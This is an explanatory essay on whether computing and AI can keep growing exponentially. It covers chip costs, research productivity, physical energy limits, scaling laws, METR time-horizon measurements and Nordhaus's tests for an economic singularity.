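Processors are harder to stack because of heat. Nvidia's H100 gives off up to 700 watts from a chip of about 8 square centimetres. Ten such layers would give off up to 7,000 watts through nearly the same surface. Flash memory avoids the problem because most of its cells are idle at any moment. Kurzweil's model for three-dimensional computing was the brain. He estimated that each of its connections performs about 200 calculations a second, ten million times slower than electronics. That slowness is a large part of why the brain can pack its circuits in three dimensions and run on about 20 watts.

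Kurzweil correctly predicted that designers would stack circuits in layers, but he was wrong about the material and the date. So far stacking has supplemented flat silicon instead of replacing it, and it has not produced the faster growth in price-performance that he expected from a new paradigm. The other big change is specialised AI chips. Much of their advantage comes from simpler arithmetic that uses fewer bits per number, and this gain runs out as the number of bits approaches one.

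### Chips, systems and customers

Growth has to continue at three levels at once: in chips, in whole systems, and in the number of people and companies that use them. If one level stalls, it holds back the others. A better chip adds little to a computer that cannot use it fully, and a better computer earns nothing if nobody buys it.

At the level of systems, the difficulty is that some work must happen in order. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, argued that if a fraction p of a job is sequential, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

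1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If a tenth of a job must run sequentially (p = 0.1), a thousand processors make it only 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster. The computer scientist John Gustafson later pointed out that users with more processors often choose a bigger job. If the sequential part stays the same size while the rest grows in proportion to the number of processors, n, the speedup is p + (1 − p) · n, or about 900 for the same p and n. Searching the web and training neural networks are jobs of this kind, which is why adding processors has remained useful since clock speeds stalled.

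Demand also limits growth, because adoption of any one product follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Chipmakers have kept growing by moving from one market to the next, from mainframes to personal computers, phones and now AI. They need each new market because the cost of staying competitive keeps rising.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2020, measured that cost in research. Their starting point is an accounting identity:

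growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats growth under Moore's law as a constant 35 percent a year. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. This "effective number of researchers" rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth did not speed up, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. Estimates of the fall across the industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which firms and projects are counted.

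They found similar declines elsewhere.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Maize yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |

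Research productivity for cotton, however, rose by 1.3 percent a year when the measure included crop protection as well as seeds.

To explain the pattern, Bloom and colleagues use a model in which each advance makes the next one harder:

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S

Steady growth in technology requires research effort to grow too. Technology grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. β is 3.4 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for chips, where a 7 percent yearly rise in effort supports 35 percent growth. Although ideas get harder to find more slowly in chips than in most fields, research productivity there has fallen quickly because the industry expanded research so fast.

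If S stops growing, this equation becomes the growth rule X′ = g · X^φ, with φ = 1 − β. For chips, φ is 0.8, and because this is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If X starts at 1 and initially grows at 35 percent a year, the solution is X = (1 + 0.07t)^5, with t in years.

| Years after effort levels off | Doubling time in years | Transistors per chip | If effort had kept growing |
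|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 14 | 33 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 80 | 1,100 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 1,800 | 40 million |

In this model, progress continues indefinitely, but it does not stay exponential if research effort is fixed. Research effort also cannot grow 7 percent a year forever in an economy that grows 3 percent a year, because chip research's share of the economy would double about every 17 years.

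### Three replies

Some critics accept the paper's numbers but object to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, questions why exponential growth should be the baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip holds about 33 million times as many transistors as it did at the start, and the next doubling adds that many again. If that doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each one adds nearly two million times as many transistors as a researcher did in the early 1970s. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's forecasts, which depend on the doublings continuing.

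The blog Nintil reworked the data on chips because Intel, by far the biggest spender, might have distorted the result. It dropped the chip designers and counted only TSMC and the companies that supply manufacturing equipment. Effort still rose 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, and the blog concluded that no plausible selection of firms gives constant productivity. It also asked why the difficulty of research should grow faster than the power of the tools, a question that the model leaves open and nobody has answered. Particle accelerators are far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but today's physicists have computers and better materials to build them with.

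The third reply disputes the measurement of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents at American firms over four decades and found that patents per unit of research have risen, while firms' growth after allowing for their patents has declined. In an earlier version of the paper, according to the magazine Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by about 50 percent after 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure of any increase. The number of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of research spending. Asterisk suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms, so good inventions spread slowly.

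That could well explain part of the slowdown in the wider economy. It explains much less about Moore's law, because Bloom and colleagues measured transistors on chips that companies made and sold. A patent count also doesn't measure the size of each improvement, so two patents that each raise density by 1 percent count for more than one that doubles it.

### The price of a chip factory

Chipmakers must pay for factories as well as research. Gordon Moore credited the investor Arthur Rock with a second law, that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, reports that TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on buildings and equipment.

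Recent estimates of the cost of an advanced chip factory are much higher than the $10 billion that was common a few years ago. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites the consulting firm IBS, which estimated $28 billion for a 2 nm factory, up from $20 billion for the previous generation. TweakTown gives $48.5 billion for TSMC's 1.4 nm plant. LaPedus, discussing Elon Musk's planned giant plant in Texas in *Foundryecosystem Report*, puts a new leading factory at $55 billion or more. These factories differ in size, so the figures exaggerate the rise in cost for a given output. IBS's two estimates are easier to compare and show a 40 percent increase in one generation.

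If Rock's law continued from $28 billion, one factory would cost about $900 billion after 20 years and $29 trillion after 40, roughly a quarter of the world's current annual output. The industry has coped with rising costs so far by concentrating production. Most chip companies gave up manufacturing, and a few foundries such as TSMC spread the cost of each factory over many customers. So few companies remain at the leading edge that the industry cannot concentrate production much further.

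Rising factory costs matter most for price-performance if they cancel the benefit of smaller transistors. IBS expects 2 nm chips to cost around 50 percent more than 3 nm chips, so they would need around 50 percent more transistors to keep the cost per transistor level. The website Live in the Future cites data from the Google engineer Milind Shah showing that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28 nm generation, around 2012. On those figures, chips have since become cheaper per calculation mainly because designers got more calculations out of each transistor.

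AI companies have kept investment going anyway. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its 2026 capital spending forecast to as much as $64 billion. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that the newest chips no longer lower costs for everyone, and that manufacturers keep shrinking transistors because AI customers will pay a premium. Transistor counts could therefore keep rising for years while the price of an ordinary calculation falls slowly. Relying on those customers also makes Moore's law dependent on a single market.

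### Whether AI could supply the researchers

AI systems could in principle supply the growing research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort as spending divided by the cost of a researcher, so if AI did a researcher's work for half the price, the same spending would count as twice the effort. Keeping Moore's law going on a constant budget would require the price of that work to fall by about 7 percent a year. The price-performance of recent chips has improved by 26 to 41 percent a year, so if AI could do all the work, cheaper computing alone would be more than enough.

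Chip research also requires physical experiments. Engineers spend weeks processing test wafers on machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Amdahl's formula applies here too. If AI made everything else instantaneous but a tenth of the work still took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. That gain is about equal to 33 years of growth in research effort at 7 percent a year, but it would happen only once unless AI also found ways to run fewer or faster experiments.

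The dispute over patents also bears on how long growth could continue. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, points out that growth needs more and better researchers if Bloom and colleagues are right, but that if Fort and colleagues are right, large numbers of AI inventors would produce patents faster than firms could turn them into growth.

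### The energy needed to erase a bit

Money and ingenuity cannot move some limits. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

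At its top 8-bit speed, the H100 uses 3.5 × 10^−13 joules per operation, 120 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But circuits that multiply two numbers erase many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. The table gives the years until chips reach the limit if calculations per kilowatt-hour double every 1.6 years, about the rate from 1946 to 2009, or every three years, a more cautious assumption.

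| Bits erased per operation | Room for improvement | Doublings | Years, doubling every 1.6 | Years, doubling every 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 million-fold | 27 | 42 | 81 |
| 100 | 1.2 million-fold | 20 | 32 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 120,000-fold | 17 | 27 | 51 |

An 8-bit multiplication takes hundreds of logic gates, so the lower rows are more realistic. Ordinary circuits will also have to use well above the minimum energy. Near the minimum, random thermal motion can flip a bit, and the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT). Limiting errors to one in 10^18 takes about 60 times Landauer's minimum, which removes another six doublings. That leaves 11 to 14 doublings, enough for roughly two to four decades.

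Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed. The minimum energy for computing falls in proportion to the temperature, but a perfect refrigerator would use just enough energy to cancel the saving, and real refrigerators use more.

Kurzweil's 2001 formula reaches this limit well before the end of the century. It predicts that a $1,000 computer will perform 2 × 10^24 calculations per second in 2045. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, the computer would draw at least 5.7 kilowatts and use about $5,000 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At 1,000 bits per calculation, it would draw at least 5.7 megawatts. The slower trend since 2001 leads to 3 × 10^18 calculations per second in 2045, which would require a minimum of only about 9 watts even at 1,000 bits per calculation.

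A computer can get around Landauer's limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so the inputs can't always be worked out from the output, and the lost information becomes heat. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a reversible machine can carry out any computation. It keeps a record of its steps, copies the answer and then runs in reverse, undoing the record step by step instead of erasing it.

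Reversible computing would remove the fixed minimum energy loss per operation, but it needs extra memory and extra steps, and its circuits lose less energy only when they switch slowly. Running them at a tenth of the speed cuts the loss per operation to about a tenth, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many circuits. Energy savings would therefore depend on hardware becoming very cheap, and reversible chips are still experimental.

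### All the sunlight that strikes the Earth

The second limit is the supply of energy, and better efficiency can only delay reaching it. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy starts from the world's present use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts) and assumes it grows by 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical rate and amounts to a tenfold increase each century.

The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, at 1,360 watts per square metre. The total is about 173,000 terawatts, or 9,600 times present energy use. Since log₁₀ 9,600 is 3.98, energy use growing tenfold per century would reach that total in 398 years.

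| Energy supply | Years until use reaches it |
|---|---|
| All sunlight striking the Earth | about 400 |
| The Sun's entire output | about 1,300 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | about 2,400 |

Because growth is exponential, these dates depend little on the exact size of the supply. If the supply is ten times larger than estimated, the limit arrives only a century later. Slower growth would delay it more, and at 1 percent a year, reaching the first limit would take about 920 years.

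Nearly all the energy people use on Earth ends up as heat, so a new source such as nuclear fusion would not solve the problem. Murphy calculates that continued growth would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. He uses this to show that growth must stop, not as a forecast, and notes that growth in energy use has been slowing for 50 years.

Limits on energy and efficiency together restrict how far computing can grow. If data centres now draw about 50 gigawatts, giving them all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would multiply their power by 3.5 million. Combined with the 120,000-fold gain in efficiency, that would allow about 39 doublings of the world's computing, which would take less than 80 years at one doubling every two years. Kurzweil's "couple of centuries" is therefore too long for irreversible computers that stay on Earth.

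### Why expansion into space cannot keep up

Leaving the Earth removes the heat problem and postpones the shortage, but no expansion can outrun light. A civilization that spread in every direction at the speed of light, c, would after t years fill a sphere of volume

V = (4/3) · π · (ct)³

Its growth per year is dV/dt = 4π · c³ · t², and dividing by V gives a growth rate of 3/t.

| Years of expansion | Maximum yearly growth | Years until the volume doubles |
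|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 |
| 150 | 2% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 |

After 150 years of expansion at a constant speed, the territory within reach grows by less than 2 percent a year, and the rate keeps falling. Growth slows further because the stars of the Milky Way lie mostly in a disc about a thousand light-years thick. Once the sphere of reachable space is wider than that, the number of stars in it grows roughly as t², or at a rate of 2/t a year, where t is the number of years since expansion began. From then on, exponential growth would have to come from using the same matter better.

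### Whether value can outgrow matter

In *This Can't Go On*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers what would happen if the world economy kept growing at 2 percent a year. It would double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The argument goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his version, in which output doubles every 15 years and grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

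Many readers objected that economic value has no fixed relation to the amount of matter used. An email takes less material than a letter and is more useful, and a better algorithm can replace a worse one on the same computer. The number of ways to arrange a set of atoms also vastly exceeds the number of atoms, so inventors will not run out of new arrangements in 10,000 years.

Murphy had tried to answer this objection with an argument about prices. If energy and materials stopped growing while the economy expanded by a factor of ten per century, physical goods would shrink from half of all spending to 5 percent after a century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and fuel would become so cheap that one person could buy the entire supply. He concludes that their prices would stop falling and that growth would then end. But growth could continue after prices stopped falling, because statisticians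 weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If physical goods stayed at half of spending and did not grow at all, the economy would still grow 2.3 percent a year as long as everything else improved by 4.6 percent. This depends on whether services can keep improving at that rate.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky imagines a year in which every second is as good as the best second of someone's life, and generously values each of those seconds at the world's present yearly output. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person living such a year, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would reach that total in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each life would have to be 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky admits that this is not a proof, but he sees no reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last that long.

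The number of possible arrangements is a weaker argument for continued growth than it seems, because different arrangements are not necessarily more valuable. A computer with ten times the memory can hold astronomically more patterns, but it runs only about ten times as many programs. The objection does show that endless growth is not strictly impossible, since prices depend on what people want and statisticians could in theory record growth forever, but it gives no good reason to expect real improvement at a steady 2 percent.

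### Decades, centuries and millennia

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that people often respond to his argument with "Call me in a few thousand years". That response is reasonable for a forecast about 2045, because limits measured in millennia show only that exponential growth is temporary. Growth could still last through everyone's lifetime or end next year. The energy supply matters over centuries for the economy and perhaps within one century for computing. Over the next few decades, the constraints are the cost of factories and research, the need for a successor to flat silicon, and the heat that ordinary circuits release.

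These periods assume today's growth rates, and the faster growth that some futurists predict would have to end sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit set by the galaxy's atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20.

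## Whether cheaper computing brings matching gains in AI and the economy

Kurzweil's forecasts require chips to keep improving for decades, AI to become more capable as computing gets cheaper, and the economy to grow as AI becomes more capable. But computing, knowledge and output have long grown at very different speeds. Hanson (1998) noted in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while over the last few centuries scientific progress had doubled roughly every 15 years and consumption per person every 35.

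### Bigger budgets and better chips

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts its training data well. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. The computing performance per dollar of recent chips doubled more slowly, every two to three years.

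Higher spending explains most of the difference. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If computation grew 4.5-fold a year, the computation each dollar bought grew by 4.5/2.4, or about 1.9-fold a year. Spending therefore accounted for 58 percent of the doublings in computation. Better chips increased the computation per dollar only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, so the rest of that increase must have come from other sources, such as arithmetic with fewer bits.

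Spending can't grow 2.4-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $80 billion in five years and more than $6 trillion in ten.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error falls as its training run grows. They call these regularities scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

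L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. L cannot fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict every next word. The computation required, C, is proportional to N times D. If developers choose the N and D that minimize L for a given C, the amount by which L exceeds 1.69 is proportional to C^(−0.15).

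| Computation | Error above the floor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 70 |
| 100 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 24 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes 30 percent of the remaining reducible error, so halving that error takes about 90 times as much computation. Reaching that level takes three years with computation growing 4.5-fold a year, and 15 years on a fixed budget with chips improving by 35 percent a year.

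Better algorithms shorten both times. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued on a fixed budget, the 15 years would shrink to about three and a half. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take computation, so a fixed budget would probably slow this progress too.

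Useful work differs from text prediction, and a modest fall in error can greatly increase the work a model can finish. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task of many steps. A model that gets 1 percent of steps wrong then has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles that length, so at 0.5 percent the model has an even chance of completing 138. A steady percentage fall in error could therefore produce exponential growth in task length, although the relation is looser in practice because real models can notice and repair mistakes.

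### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length directly. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They paid experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, timed them, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

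p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's "50 percent time horizon". The chance reaches 80 percent only on shorter tasks. With b = 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 percent chance on tasks of 10 hours.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed on another third.

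| Model | 50 percent horizon | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | March 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | November 2026 |

The original paper found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would have reached about six hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The table is consistent with this, since an increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months is 5.6 doublings, or one about every 3.6 months.

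The exact values are much less certain than the trend. Few tasks are long enough to test the best models. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that its suite could not give reliable values above 16 hours. In November it released results from a suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

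Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, which moves the line on a logarithmic plot upward without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with several assumptions about human times. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, the long tasks would look too short, which could also distort the slope.

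A doubling of task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some earlier progress look faster than it was. It doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had horizons above 30 minutes by early 2025, and difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond that point.

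### From test tasks to ordinary work

The more serious doubt is about the kind of task in METR's original suite, which consists of self-contained problems that a program can mark automatically. Developers can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a good mark. This is harder for work whose success is vaguely defined or takes months to judge, such as choosing a research direction.

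METR's November suite included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies point to a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam didn't use horizons measured by METR. But a factor of 33 is only about five doublings,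 so if both horizons grew equally fast, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months. That would hardly affect a forecast for 2045. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

### Progress on a scale without a natural unit

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Its formula treats a model's result on a benchmark as

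S(a · (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests, and the index keeps rising after models reach nearly full marks on older ones.

Steady progress appears as linear growth on this index, a fixed number of points a year, but as exponential growth in task length on METR's scale. Neither scale is more correct, because ability has no natural unit like a dollar or a calculation per second. Whether AI improves exponentially therefore depends partly on the chosen scale. Speed-ups are easier to interpret, since they appear on both scales. Epoch found that the best scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

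The pace has since increased again, at least at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

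Models with high scores on the index have not done office work dependably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Progress on tests has nevertheless surprised most people who tried to predict it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would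 be 32 percent at the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

Linear thinking, which Kurzweil blames for most bad long-range forecasts, can't explain all of these misses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that started from METR's exponential trend, which implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and the November figure of a work week is at the top of the range. The exponential forecast was too low because the trend had steepened.

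Two years of faster progress can't show how long the faster pace will last. Some of that progress came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which may be another S-curve, and all of it took place while budgets were growing rapidly. Still, the record shows that AI can improve faster than chips do.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar on recent chips | 26–41% | 2–3 years |
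| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4-fold | 9–10 months |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | 5–6 months |
| Length of test task that AI can finish | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| US productivity, 1985–2019 | 1.6% | 44 years |

The last row comes from *Halfway to the Singularity*, which reports that US productivity rose by 73 percent over those 35 years. The contrast is partly due to timing, because the row ends before the recent advances in AI. But computing had already improved enormously by 2019, and productivity had grown more slowly than in the previous 35 years, when it rose by 112 percent.

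### Whether computing can replace other inputs

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains how one sector can advance rapidly with little effect on the wider economy. Software can't replace food, and producing most things takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Rapid progress in computing raises overall growth only if computing can replace those other inputs.

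Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with computing as computing gets cheaper. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 1 percent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1, and each input keeps the same share of total cost. Computing's share rises as it gets cheaper if the elasticity is above 1, and falls if it is below 1.

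The table shows the effect in a simple economy whose output depends equally on computing (K) and labour (L), with labour fixed at 1. Output is [½K^r + ½L^r]^(1/r), where r is 1 minus the inverse of the elasticity. When the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes √(KL).

| Computing | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
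| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 0.5, even unlimited computing can only double output, because the shortage of labour limits production. If the elasticity is 2, output can grow without limit as computing increases.

Growth can then accelerate, because an economy can invest part of its output in more computing. In a simulation, Nordhaus kept labour constant, let computing equipment improve by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. By then, owners of capital received almost all the income, but wages were still growing by 200 percent a year in year 80, because total income grew faster than labour's share of it fell.

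Nordhaus calls this outcome a singularity, although output in his equations always stays finite. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, as knowledge does in Kurzweil's model.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would raise overall growth. In US data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, categories with falling prices instead tended to lose a little of their share, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories of information technology did gain share as they got cheaper, but Nordhaus found no consistent sign that the lower prices were the cause.

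He then proposed six tests for production and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
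| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains visible in other industries | No broad speed-up outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as the moment when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In the simulation, growth passed that rate when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. Extending the recent rise in that share gives a date of 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital.

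These dates deserve less weight than the tests, because Nordhaus extended capital's share along a straight line even though growth accelerates in his own model. In the simulation, capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off, so its rise in the US could be an early sign of a takeoff. But Nordhaus says the causes of the US rise are poorly understood. Overall, the tests show that computing had not transformed the American economy by about 2015, despite seventy years of very rapid improvement.

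Whether that still holds depends on whether AI changes the elasticity. In Nordhaus's example of an aeroplane cockpit, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for labour. Until recently, nearly all automation was of the first kind, which leaves people as the bottleneck. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had described a race in which innovation creates new tasks for people while machines take over old ones. Nordhaus argues that people would lose this race if machines could automate tasks faster than new ones appeared.

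In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo later worked out the extreme case, in which AI can do all the work that growth requires. In this model, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, labour's share of income approaches zero, and output grows as fast as the supply of computing. Limits on chip factories and energy therefore become limits on the whole economy. The result also requires AI to take over every bottleneck, including work that depends on judgement, where METR found AI models weakest.

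### What happens when the price halves

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin (2005) considered the demand for computing and asked what a thousandfold improvement over twenty years would do. Computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then shrink toward zero. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with music and photography, and each activity would then improve as fast as computing. Quiggin estimated that progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent when communications became digital around 1990.

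A sector's contribution to overall growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. A sector that grows 70 percent a year and has 5 percent of spending adds 3.5 percentage points to overall growth. If its share shrinks to 0.5 percent, it adds only 0.35 points.

That share depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Use is proportional to price^(−e), so spending, which is price times use, is proportional to price^(1−e). If use doubles when the price halves, e is 1 and spending stays the same. The last column of the table shows ten halvings, which amount to Quiggin's thousandfold improvement.

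| Elasticity | Use after one halving | Spending after one halving | Spending after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.14 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 32 |

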